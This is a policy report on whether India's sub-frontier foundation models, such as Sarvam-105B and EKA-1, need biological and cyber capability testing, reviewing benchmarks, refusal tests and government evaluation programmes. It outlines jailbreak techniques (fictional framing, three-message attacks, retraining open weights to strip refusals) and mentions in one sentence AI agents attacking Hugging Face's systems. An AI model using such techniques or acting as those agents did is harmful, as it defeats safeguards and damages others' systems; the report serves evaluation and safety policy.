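# Whether Indian Foundation Models Behind the Frontier Need Dangerous-Capability Testing

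## Indian foundation models and how far they stand behind the frontier

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, trained on very broad data, that its developers or others then adapt to many tasks. Ravindran, who heads the school of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, gives large language models as an example. These learn from and produce text, and a single one can translate a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry.

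The Indian government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, partly to get foundation models built in India (Sachdeva, *From Proposals to Products*). The programme gives selected teams subsidised computing power and pays some of their research costs. It received more than 500 proposals and chose twelve teams, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. The resulting models are usually called sovereign models because India builds them with public support to avoid depending on foreign ones. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of Sarvam AI, the most prominent of the twelve, warned in November 2026 that foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony (*Business Standard*, 2026).

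None of these models comes close to the strongest in the world, which raises the question of whether anyone should test if they could help a person carry out a biological or cyber attack. The argument against testing is that an attacker can already download a foreign model that is about as good, so the extra (or "marginal") risk of an Indian release is small. On today's general scores, that argument is fairly strong, and it counts against copying the large testing programmes of the leading American companies. It is not conclusive, though, because general scores are only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities, developers cannot recall downloaded weights, safeguards may fail more often in Indian languages, and Indian developers intend to build much larger models. The reasonable answer is probably a small test that compares each release with the best model anyone can already download, followed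 by closer testing only if the new model does better or its makers built it for a risky field.

### Weights, experts and the frontier

A language model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. Anyone can download a model with open weights, run it on their own machines without being monitored, and alter it by training it further. Sarvam AI published its two main models under the Apache licence, which allows all of this as well as commercial use.

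Most of the new Indian models are mixtures of experts, which makes their size easy to misread. In an ordinary "dense" network, every parameter helps process every token (a word or a piece of one). A mixture-of-experts network replaces part of a layer with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Sarvam-105B has 128 experts, of which the router picks eight, according to Sarvam AI's description of the model on the download site Hugging Face. One further expert runs on every token. The model has about 106 billion parameters in total but uses only 10.3 billion of them on any one token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the number used per token largely determines how much computation each token takes. Sarvam-105B therefore needs much less computation to run than a dense model of the same size.

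The frontier means the most capable general-purpose models in the world at a given date. Sub-frontier models are clearly less capable than the frontier models of the same date. Because these terms are relative, a frontier model can become sub-frontier while keeping all its abilities, including any dangerous ones.

### Three kinds of safety test

"Safety testing" can refer to quite different exercises.

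A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model can contribute to serious harm, whether or not it would normally refuse. In CyberGym, a computer security test, the tester gives the model the code of a real piece of software and a description of a known flaw in it, and the model has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. Testers have to work at drawing out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, because otherwise a low score may only reflect poor prompts.

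A refusal test measures whether a model declines harmful requests. A tester might send several hundred such requests in Hindi, including some asking how to make a nerve agent, and count how many the model refuses. A model that refuses them all gets full marks, but the tester does not learn whether it could have given working instructions.

Testers can also measure how well a model's safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them, for example by disguising a request about nerve agents as a scene in a novel. If the weights are open, they can briefly retrain the model on examples of answers that comply with requests, then ask again. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes collecting adversarial prompts by automated search and training the models to answer them safely. Such training can raise refusal rates and defeat some tricks, but it does not show what the model could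 do for a user who had removed the refusals.

The results can easily conflict. A weak model may be harmless even without safeguards, while a capable model that refuses every harmful request may become dangerous within hours of its release. The dispute over Indian models is mainly about dangerous-capability tests, although the other two affect how much those tests matter.

### The models

The table gives the main language models that teams have released with IndiaAI support. Parameter counts are in billions.

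| Model | Developer | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Param2 | BharatGen | February 2026 | about 17 | about 2.4 |
| Sarvam-30B | Sarvam AI | March 2026 | 32 | 2.4 |
| Sarvam-105B | Sarvam AI | March 2026 | 106 | 10.3 |
| EKA-1 | Soket AI | November 2026 | 26.3 | 3.6 |
| Dhīr 2B and 5B | ZenteiQ | November 2026 | 2 and 5 (by name) | not stated |
| Chariot-1 | Chariot | November 2026 | 10.7 | 4 |

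Sarvam AI trained both of its models from scratch, entirely in India, on computers that the IndiaAI Mission provided. The larger model, Sarvam-105B, was trained on 12 trillion tokens and runs the company's assistant, Indus. The smaller, Sarvam-30B, was trained on 16 trillion tokens and runs the company's conversational agents. Sarvam AI has also tuned the smaller model to work on a laptop.

"From scratch" means the developers did not start from somebody else's model. Not every Indian project meets that standard. Avataar AI, another of the twelve teams, made its video generator Varya by distilling a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which means training a new model on the older one's outputs. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) proposes a three-tier scale, from fully indigenous models down to adapted foreign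 ones. Agarwal and Jain care about the scale for reasons of sovereignty and funding, but it also has some bearing on testing. If a developer adapts a well-known foreign model, earlier tests of that model give at least a starting estimate of what the new one can do, which nobody has for a model trained from scratch.

BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, presented Param2, which covers 22 Indian languages, at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Business Today (2026) puts the consortium's government support at Rs 989 crore (9.89 billion rupees), the largest award in its round. Krutrim-2 comes from a private company outside the twelve. Agarwal and Jain found scores for it in only three areas. Krutrim now combines a cloud computing business with a consumer assistant, according to *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* (Madgula, 2026).

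In early November 2026 the IndiaAI Mission released two more model families, according to the IANS report *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). ZenteiQ's Dhīr models are small enough to run offline on a phone, and their intended users include defence and government bodies. Soket AI designed EKA-1 for mathematics, code and "agentic" work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out many steps by itself. Soket AI's chief executive, Abhishek Upperwal, said the company had tailored the model to Indian banking, financial services and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters here because much of what helps a defender find a software flaw also helps an attacker. Evertiq's *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India* (2026) reported the release of EKA-1's weights on 3 December. The IndiaAI Mission led that funding round, according to Telecompaper's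 *India's Soket AI raises USD 27 million to develop AI foundation models*, so the government is now an investor in the company as well as a supplier of computing power.

Chariot-1 followed on 26 November, with a language model in three sizes and a speech generator for English and ten Indian languages. The official statement quoted in IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) includes Chariot among the first four teams that the Mission selected, but PTI's *India Selects 3 AI Teams for Foundation Models* lists those four as Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI. Chariot is probably Gan AI's successor. Faisal (2026), in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*, names Suvrat Bhooshan as one of Chariot's two founders, and the investment firm Peak XV says he founded Gan AI in 2021. No official source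 appears to confirm the connection.

### The size of the gap

Agarwal and Jain, who work at the government authority that runs India's national identity system, made the most systematic comparison so far. In August 2026 they gathered published scores for Indian models, four frontier models and three foreign models in a middle group, but ran no tests of their own. Sarvam-105B scored highest among the Indian models on every test in the table below.

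| Test | Sarvam-105B | Best of the middle group (Inkling) | Best frontier model surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 81.7 | not reported | 91.6 (Claude Opus 5) |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 87.2 | 94.1 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| BrowseComp | 49.5 | 77.1 | 91.2 (Kimi K3) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 11.2 (tool use unclear) | 46.0 | 64.7 (Claude Opus 5) |

MMLU-Pro is a broad exam in academic and professional subjects, with up to ten answer options per question. GPQA Diamond is narrower and harder. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its multiple-choice questions so that an educated outsider would struggle even with a search engine. Sarvam-105B gets about one GPQA Diamond question in five wrong, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about one in seventeen. Error rates are more informative here than the difference in scores, because "15 points behind" makes the gap sound smaller than it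 is.

BrowseComp requires a model to search the web for hard-to-find facts, often over many steps. It is the fairest comparison of the four because Indian, middle-group and frontier developers all report a score on it. Sarvam-105B completes about half the tasks, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completes about nine in ten.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions from experts in many disciplines. The gap looks most dramatic on this test, but these figures also need the most caution. Agarwal and Jain list Sarvam-105B's 11.2 among scores obtained "with tools", meaning that the model could use aids such as web search. Sarvam AI's own release gives the same score without mentioning tools, although it does mention them for a mathematics contest. If the company ran the exam without tools, the score is not directly comparable with Claude Opus 5's 64.7, and the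 real gap could be a good deal narrower, though it would still be large.

Inkling, a model in the middle group from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, is much larger than Sarvam-105B. It has about 975 billion parameters in total, roughly nine times as many, and 41 billion active, roughly four times as many. Given this difference in size, Inkling's lead does not show that Indian developers use their resources badly, but it does show that a model can be well short of the frontier and still far ahead of India's best.

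The gap disappears on easier tests. Sarvam-105B scores 98.6 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 90.6 on MMLU, the older and simpler version of MMLU-Pro. Both tests are saturated, with so many models scoring near the maximum that the results no longer distinguish them. Sarvam-30B, with less than a quarter of Sarvam-105B's active parameters, scores 97.0 on MATH-500 but trails it by 14 points on BrowseComp. The frontier developers in the survey no longer report MATH-500 or MMLU, so there are no frontier scores to compare with the Indian models' best results. Sarvam AI's model description places Sarvam-105B "within a narrow margin of frontier models", which is defensible on some tests but clearly wrong on BrowseComp, at least against the models of August.

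Hard tests are also more relevant to dangerous capabilities, because breaking into a network or working out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing is more like a long search task than an exam question. Still, using these tests to judge dangerous capabilities means inferring them from general ability. Agarwal and Jain found no Indian score on any of their four cybersecurity benchmarks, or on the scientific ones, which include a test about laboratory protocols. They rightly insist that a missing score is not evidence that a model lacks the ability.

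The gap can also be measured in time. When Sarvam AI released its models in March 2026, it compared Sarvam-105B with four larger models from the first half of 2025. Sarvam-105B scored 11.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, above DeepSeek's R1 (8.5) and Claude Sonnet 4 (9.6) but below Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (12.1) and OpenAI's o4-mini (14.3). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software faults, it scored 45.0, while the other four scored between 48.9 and 68.1. India's best model was thus roughly level with mid-range foreign models about ten months older, and weaker than them at practical programming.

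The frontier has moved since the August survey. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 74.2 for Fable 5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, nearly ten points above the survey's best. Sarvam AI's online service now also runs on newer weights, labelled 105B-1711, according to the company's documentation page *Sarvam-105B*. The page still lists the scores from March, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update narrowed the gap.

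### Compared with open models of the same size

How much risk an Indian model adds depends less on how far it is behind the frontier than on how it compares with models people can already download. In its release, Sarvam AI compares Sarvam-105B with three open-weight models of broadly similar total size, all released in the second half of 2025: gpt-oss-120B from OpenAI, GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Qwen3-Next-80B from Alibaba.

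| Test | Sarvam-105B | gpt-oss-120B | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 81.7 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 80.1 | 75.0 | 77.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 71.7 | 72.3 | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| Beyond AIME (mathematics) | 69.1 | 51.0 | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 45.0 | 50.6 | 57.6 | 34.5 |
| Tau2 (multi-step tasks with tools) | 68.3 | 65.8 | 53.2 | 55.0 |

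Sarvam-105B performs at a similar level to these models. It leads clearly on Tau2 and beats gpt-oss-120B by a large margin on Beyond AIME. But gpt-oss-120B scores higher, mostly by small margins, on eight of the thirteen tests where Sarvam AI reports results for both. This is a respectable result for a company training its first model of this size. It also means that the March 2026 release did not make a clearly higher level of general ability publicly available.

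Small differences in such tables deserve little weight, because scores depend on how the tester runs the test. Sarvam AI reports that Sarvam-30B scored 92.1 on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* lists 84.8 for the same model and test. Both companies had a product to promote, but the different scores don't necessarily mean that either was dishonest.

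Soket AI's report also compares smaller models. Its EKA-1 scored 95.1 on HumanEval, the highest of eight models. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, it scored 80.5, well above Sarvam-30B (69.9) but below Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B (91.9) and Google's Gemma-4-26B (89.4). EKA-1's scores may rise because it had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, a later training stage that most of the other models had already been through.

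If Indian models offer something that foreign ones lack, it is probably in Indian languages. A model that explained chemistry far better in Tamil or Bengali than any foreign model could help someone who reads little English, even if it knew no more chemistry than other models. The evidence conflicts. Sarvam AI translated 110 prompts into 22 Indian languages and had Google's Gemini 3 judge pairs of answers. Sarvam-105B won 90% of the comparisons on average, and 84% in science, mathematics and coding. Soket AI tested smaller models on MILU, an exam-style test of knowledge and understanding in Indian languages, and there the Indian models did worse than the foreign ones. EKA-1 scored 49.9 and Sarvam-30B 48.3, against 69.6 for Gemma-4-26B and 72.6 for Muse-Glimmer, another foreign model. Sarvam AI's test gave credit for fluency and correct script as well as usefulness, whereas MILU scores depend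 mostly on knowing the answer. On these results, Indian models may well write better Hindi or Tamil than foreign models, but there isn't good reason to assume that they know more in those languages.

Open models stronger than any of these are also available. In October 2026 the French company Mistral announced ML4, which it ranks among the best open-weight systems in the world and describes as particularly capable in cybersecurity, according to International Business Times' *Mistral Unveils Massive New AI Model* (2026). Indian users may be able to get such models from an Indian company. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan note in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?* that Sarvam AI has announced a service that will run other developers' open-weight models, including several Chinese ones, for its customers.

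## What Indian model builders and the government test today

Neither Indian developers nor the Indian government appears to have published a test of how much an Indian model could help with a biological or cyber attack. Sarvam AI has described how it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology has released a set of tests that includes refusals in Indian languages. This work is useful, but it concerns whether a model will help an attacker, and a user who downloads the weights can change that. Developers may also have run tests without publishing them.

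### Sarvam AI

Sarvam AI has published more than any other Indian developer, though its account of safety training is only one paragraph in its March 2026 release. The company first built a dataset of risky requests, some standard and some specific to India, and sorted them using a single list of risk categories. It also wrote an internal model specification, a document setting out how a model should behave, inspired by those that frontier companies have published. It added the adversarial prompts from its automated search to the same dataset and paired each with a safe answer for the models to imitate.

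This is a fairly ordinary way to teach a model to refuse. The release does not include the risk categories, the specification, the number of prompts or the rate at which the finished models refuse. The automated search is a form of red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), but its purpose here was to supply training examples. Measuring the result would take a fresh set of prompts, because a model's responses to prompts it was trained on are a poor test of how it handles new ones.

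Sarvam AI's description of its training gives another reason to test the finished model. The company describes safety work only in the supervised stage, where a model learns by copying good answers. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, it rewarded the model for correct results, for following instructions and for clear, well-formatted answers. It doesn't mention a reward for refusing dangerous requests. Later training of this kind can weaken habits that a model learned earlier, but the description isn't enough to tell whether that happened here.

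Sarvam AI could easily build a refusal test in the same format as its comparison of answers in Indian languages. For that comparison, it rendered every translated prompt in both the native script and the Latin alphabet, which made 4,840 versions, and it published the prompts and the evaluation data.

The documents that accompany the models add little about safety. Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*, the download page for a compressed version of the larger model, covers architecture, performance and installation but has no section on safety. The company's documentation page for developers lists only one known limitation, which is that the model reasons by default and can use up a user's token allowance before the answer appears. Leading American companies usually publish a system card with a new model, often with many pages on biological and cyber tests.

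On 22 November 2026 Sarvam AI released new weights for the larger model as Sarvam-105B-1711. The tests it reported with the release measure how useful the model is. Its average score across eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and its score for Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1, according to 葉 (2026), in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*. The model card attributes the results to internal testing, as Kanchwala notes in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Neither account mentions a new test of refusals or of biological or cyber ability, and the documentation page lists none.

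There is no public sign that new safety tests came with Sarvam AI's update. The conversational tests probably have little to do with hacking, and higher scores on them do not make the model dangerous. But the company reports large improvements in following instructions and using software tools, and both abilities matter for carrying out long tasks. Sarvam AI therefore cannot assume that any safety findings about the March weights also apply to the updated ones.

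Outsiders can test both Sarvam models without the company's help because the weights are public. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, scored them on general ability and found them ahead of Sarvam-M, an earlier and smaller model. It also runs a Safety Index that checks whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, but it shows that independent safety testing can be done without waiting for a developer or a ministry.

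### The other developers

The best public evidence on the remaining developers is the survey by Agarwal and Jain. They found that only Sarvam AI, of the twelve organisations that the IndiaAI Mission supports, had published standard benchmark results across several areas of ability. BharatGen had published limited results, mostly on Indian languages. The other ten had published no results in any of the survey's eight areas, which ranged from general reasoning and programming to cybersecurity and scientific research.

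The figure of ten includes Avataar AI, although Agarwal and Jain's own table lists limited results for it. This is probably because Avataar AI's model generates videos, whereas the survey looked at how well models understand them. The figure also includes Gnani AI, which reported a score of 37.99% on a test of calling software functions, another skill outside the survey's eight areas. Agarwal and Jain found no standard results for the other eight organisations, including Soket AI, ZenteiQ and Tech Mahindra's Maker's Lab. Some of these had not yet released a model, so there may have been nothing to test.

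Part of the finding is out of date. Soket AI has since published scores for EKA-1, and ZenteiQ has released its Dhīr models. As Agarwal and Jain expected, more results will probably follow when other teams finish their models.

Agarwal and Jain left safety out of their survey, so it does not show whether BharatGen, Krutrim, Soket AI, ZenteiQ, Gnani AI or Tech Mahindra train their models to refuse harmful requests or red-team them before release. A company that has not published a score on a widely used knowledge test seems unlikely to have published one on biological risk, though it may test for that risk privately.

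A score may be missing because the developer never ran the test, because it kept the result private, perhaps for commercial reasons, or because the test doesn't apply to that kind of model. In the case of dangerous capabilities, a developer that found its model could help an attacker would also have good reason not to publish the details. But it could still disclose that it had run the test, who ran it and roughly how the model compared with others, none of which would be much use to an attacker.

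The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If developers test privately, a disclosure rule would fix most of the problem at little cost. If they don't test, somebody has to find the money and specialists to do it. Agarwal and Jain favour disclosure for developers that receive public support. These developers would report scores on an agreed set of benchmarks, explain the test conditions, let outsiders run some of the tests and repeat them after updates. The proposal mainly covers general ability, though Agarwal and Jain add that a national framework should eventually cover safety too.

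The public support is indirect. Kanchwala reports that, according to Sarvam AI co-founder Pratyush Kumar, the IndiaAI Mission gave about 20 startups a 40% discount on computing, and the subsidy went to the cloud companies, not to Sarvam AI. A condition on discounted computing could apply to a developer just as well as a condition on a grant.

### The blank in cybersecurity

Agarwal and Jain's section on cybersecurity comes closest to the question of dangerous capability. They looked for results on four benchmarks that measure how well a model finds or exploits software flaws, and no Indian model had a published score on any of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6 on CyberGym, which requires a model to trigger a known flaw, and 93 on CVE-Bench when allowed one attempt. It scored about 70 on ExploitBench, level with Claude Opus 5. On ExploitGym, it scored 25 with two hours and 35 with six.

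Developers outside India also reported no cybersecurity scores for the three foreign models in the survey's middle group or for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, the two Chinese models among the four at the frontier. Every reported score came from the model's own developer. Agarwal and Jain gave the field two points out of eight on their index of how mature and verifiable its evaluation is, and gave India zero out of two for coverage.

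They conclude that nothing follows from the public record about the cyber ability of Indian models. This is right about direct evidence, but general scores strongly suggest that Sarvam-105B would do much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. The inference is shakier for EKA-1, because its maker says it tailored the model partly to cybersecurity, and specialised training can lift a model's ability in one field well above what its general scores suggest.

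Biology has a similar gap. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5 on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, and no Indian model had a score. None of the surveyed models, from any country, had a reported result on LAB-Bench, a broader set of questions about practical biology. These tests measure ordinary scientific competence, which is only part of what an attacker needs, but they would provide a starting point.

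### The guidelines and the institute

The government's main policy document in this area is the India AI Governance Guidelines, which it unveiled in November 2025. Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, presented them, according to the state's Digital India programme. Ravindran of IIT Madras chaired the drafting committee.

The guidelines rest on seven principles, called sutras: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandable systems, and safety with resilience and sustainability. The Press Information Bureau describes the approach as "techno-legal", which roughly means that technical design should help enforce the rules. The guidelines recommend relying on existing laws and voluntary commitments rather than a new AI act. They also recommend a risk assessment method that reflects Indian conditions and a national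 database of AI incidents.

None of this requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. An incident database could be very helpful for fraud or deepfakes, because there are many cases and regulators can learn from the early ones. It is less helpful for rare, severe harms, particularly if the model's weights are public, because the developer then cannot withdraw the model after the first incident.

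The guidelines assign the technical work to the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced at the end of January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design, in which the IndiaAI Mission incubates a central hub and universities, research bodies and companies join as spokes. The spokes take on projects from the mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which funds safety research.

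Official descriptions since then do not quite agree on whether the institute exists. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau listed it among new institutions India was establishing. A month later New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it as already working to build safety, security and trust among AI stakeholders. But in October, more than twenty months after the announcement, Sudeep Shrivastava, the chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, said the mission intended to add projects once the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

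These statements can all be true if the institute works as a network of projects and still lacks its own formal legal or administrative basis. The ministry can move faster when it chooses. On 13 April 2026, about five months after the guidelines called for a governance group, it set up an AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate policy across ministries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. The group can set policy, but it is not a laboratory. A dangerous-capability test needs secure computers, staff who can run models on them and specialists who can judge the answers.

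Shrivastava does take the danger seriously, and cited Anthropic's restricted model Mythos and attacks by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face's systems as reasons why AI needs proper regulation and guardrails. Both examples involve foreign frontier systems. That may be the right priority, but it suggests that the government sees dangerous capability mainly as something that comes from abroad.

### The thirteen projects

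Shrivastava put the number of Safe and Trusted AI projects at thirteen. The mission had chosen eight in October 2024 and another five about a year later. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | Projects | What they work on |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 4 | Synthetic data to reduce bias, bias in healthcare systems, tools for assessing fairness, gender bias in models for farming |
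| Deepfakes | 3 | Detection of false images, video and voices |
| Privacy and unlearning | 2 | Training that protects personal data, removal of learned information from models |
| Auditing and governance | 2 | ParakhAI, a toolkit for auditing algorithms, and Track-LLM, for assessing the risk and transparency of language models |
| Explanation | 1 | Explainable and privacy-preserving AI for security |
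| Security of AI systems | 1 | Anvil, a penetration-testing and evaluation tool for language models |

Most of the thirteen projects concern harms that people in India already suffer, such as deepfakes used in ordinary fraud. That is a defensible way to spend a small budget. None of the projects has biological or cyber capability as its stated subject.

Anvil does penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with permission to find its weak points before somebody hostile does. The system it attacks is the language model itself. Its testers might try to make a bank's chatbot reveal private data or ignore its instructions. A dangerous-capability test instead measures how well the model can attack something else, such as the bank's network. A model could do very well on one test and badly on the other. Anvil could still help measure how easily safeguards fail, and the people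 who build it presumably have some of the skills that a cyber capability test requires.

### Inspect India Evals

The government's most direct contribution to testing is *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of six tests published in July under the ministry's name. The tests run on Inspect, the open-source testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, and anyone can download the code and questions. The ministry ran the tests on five open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, each compressed enough to fit on a single graphics card.

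The only Indian model among them was Sarvam-M, which Sarvam AI no longer offers through its online service. The trial included no models from the IndiaAI Mission's current programme. Sarvam-105B would have been too large for the ministry's 40-gigabyte card. Sarvam-30B, which had been available since March, would probably have fitted, because it has about as many parameters as the largest model in the trial.

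| Score, % | Sarvam-M 24B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B | DeepSeek-R1 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in 16 languages | 46.2 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 80.6 | 26.2 |
| Avoiding social bias | 60 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Resisting multi-turn attempts | 80 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Public digital services | 100 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
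| Indian cultural knowledge | 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

These percentages are less reliable than they look because the ministry's pilot used only five samples for each model in each module. In most rows, 100% means five out of five and 40% means two out of five. The full collection contains more than 825 items. The ministry warns that the results are only indicative and recommends at least 50 samples per task.

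**Knowledge.** The first module uses multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, on 29 subjects, translated into fifteen languages, with an English version for comparison. The ministry seems to have asked each model five questions per language, or 80 in total. Three of the five models scored not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. DeepSeek-R1 scored much higher, but its score is hard to trust because several of its results for single languages are 50% or 66.7%, which no model can score on five questions. Its results would fit 25 correct answers out of 31, which suggests that the scoring program discarded most of its replies. If so, its lead may partly depend on which replies were counted.

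**Social bias.** BharatBBQ adapts an American test to Indian conditions and adds categories such as caste and region. Some of its questions describe a situation without giving enough information to answer. A model shows bias if it picks the person who fits a stereotype instead of replying that it cannot tell.

The fourth module, which tests refusals, is the most relevant to this report. It consists of 50 harmful requests that a model should always refuse, on subjects such as cybercrime, violence, fraud, drug synthesis and child exploitation, in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. The ministry's description also gives a total of 200 prompts, although 50 requests in five languages would make 250. All five models in the pilot refused every request.

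A perfect score on five samples is very weak evidence that a model reliably refuses harmful requests. If a model refuses a share r of all harmful requests, the chance that it refuses five in a row is r⁵. A model that complied with one request in five would still get a perfect score about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and one that refused only 55% of requests would get one about one time in twenty. By the same one-in-twenty standard, a perfect score on 50 independent prompts would rule out refusal rates below about 94%, rather than 55%.

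Five samples also cannot cover five languages properly, since at best each model faced one request per language. *Inspect India Evals* was partly a response to the worry that models which refuse in English may comply in Bengali or Assamese, but the pilot was too small to detect this unless the models complied nearly every time. The refusal module doesn't include Assamese.

In the jailbreak module, the tester spreads an attack over three messages. The first sets up a fictional frame, the second makes the harmful request and the third tries to extract an answer. The tester may, for example, pose as an official or ask the model to play an unrestricted researcher. The attacks have versions in English and six Indian languages.

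The models resisted between 40% and 80% of these attempts, and even the best, Gemma 2 and Sarvam-M, gave way once in five tries. This result is more informative than the perfect refusals because it suggests that the same models fail under modest pressure. The ranking means little, however, because a score of four out of five is compatible with a true resistance rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%, and the ministry's statistical test found no significant difference between the best and worst models (p = 0.52). *Inspect India Evals* attributes DeepSeek-R1's low score, two refusals out of five, to its long chains of reasoning, which attackers can supposedly turn against it. That may be right, but five attempts are too few to establish it.

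**Public digital services.** This module covers Aadhaar, the national identity system; UPI, the payments network; Bhashini, the government's translation platform; and digital lending. It sensibly penalises both harmful answers and needless refusals. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to fool an Aadhaar check but should explain how to enrol. The published score combines the two kinds of mistake, so DeepSeek-R1's 20% could mean that it helped fraudsters or that it turned away honest users, and a bank choosing a model would want to know which. The gap between DeepSeek-R1's one correct answer out of five and the top score of five was the only difference the ministry found to be statistically significant (p = 0.048). Even that result is doubtful, because the ministry compared the best and worst of five models on several tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

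The last module tests cultural knowledge with 300 open-ended questions on subjects such as the constitution and farm policy. Another language model marks each answer against a list of facts it should contain.

In several modules, the framework uses Llama 3.1 8B to grade answers that simple word matching cannot. This model was also one of the five under test, and it scored lowest on knowledge in Indian languages. It therefore sometimes graded its own answers, in languages it may not process well. The ministry chose it because it runs locally and costs nothing to call, which is a fair reason for a pilot. For a test that decided anything important, human speakers of each language ought to check a sample of the grades.

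### What a refusal score leaves out

The refusal module includes requests for help with hacking and malware. In one sense it tests cyber risk, because a model that refuses such requests is less useful to a casual criminal. But like any refusal test, it doesn't measure what the model could do if it complied.

In the ministry's pilot, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen received identical scores, although they are unlikely to be equally good at programming. The score measures only whether a model complies with harmful requests. Failing the test also doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because a weak model may agree to write malware and then produce code that doesn't run.

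A test of cyber capability would need a version of the model that does not refuse and a task with a checkable result, as in CyberGym. The closest test in *Inspect India Evals* is a set of multiple-choice exam questions at school and college level, which covers computer security, biology and chemistry. The published results do not give separate scores for each subject.

The ministry's choice of software makes it easier to add capability tests. Inspect was designed to run them as well as refusal tests, and its public library already includes several on cybersecurity and hazardous knowledge. Running one on Sarvam-30B would mostly take computing time and someone's time, although getting the best performance out of the model would take more skill.

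### Does India lack safety benchmarks?

*Inspect India Evals*, which has refusal and jailbreak tests in Indian languages, appeared three months before the October conference where Shrivastava spoke. Academic researchers have also studied refusals in those languages. Business Standard reports that Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the conference that India had yet to produce a single AI safety benchmark, which was wrong if taken literally.

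Still, Vatsa has a point, because India's better-known benchmarks measure language and knowledge. AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, helped create IndicGLUE, which tests skills such as recognising names and judging sentiment in eleven languages, and MILU, the exam-style test on which foreign models did better than Indian ones. SANSKRITI covers Indian culture, and IndicParam covers languages with little written material online. Krutrim and Sarvam AI each use their own benchmarks. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model would help a criminal.

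Indian developers haven't settled on a common test even for language ability. Agarwal and Jain found that Sarvam-30B had a published score on MILU but Sarvam-105B did not, while Param2 was released with results on a mostly different set of benchmarks. Some benchmarks also have links to the developers whose models they assess. IndicParam, for example, tests Param2 and has authors from BharatGen, which developed that model. So far, no major developer seems to report results on the safety benchmark *Inspect India Evals*, so having it is not much better than the absence Vatsa described.

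India needs its own benchmarks for caste bias, Aadhaar fraud and refusals in Tamil, because foreign tests mostly ignore them. But Indian testers could use existing cyber benchmarks as they are, since a software flaw is the same in any country. For biological and cyber capability, India lacks published results more than it lacks tests.

### Who tests what

The table covers evidence published up to early December 2026. "Not surveyed" means that Agarwal and Jain did not look at that kind of test, and the developer may well have done some.

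| Who | Refusals and jailbreaks | Biological or cyber capability | Other published testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI, models of March 2026 | Describes safety training; no scores in the release | No scores in the release | Broad tests of general ability and Indian languages |
| Sarvam AI, 105B-1711 | No new test reported | No new test reported | Internal tests of conversational agents and Indian languages |
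| BharatGen | Not surveyed | No benchmark score found in August | Limited, mostly Indian languages |
| Krutrim | Not surveyed | No benchmark score found in August | General knowledge, programming, Indian languages |
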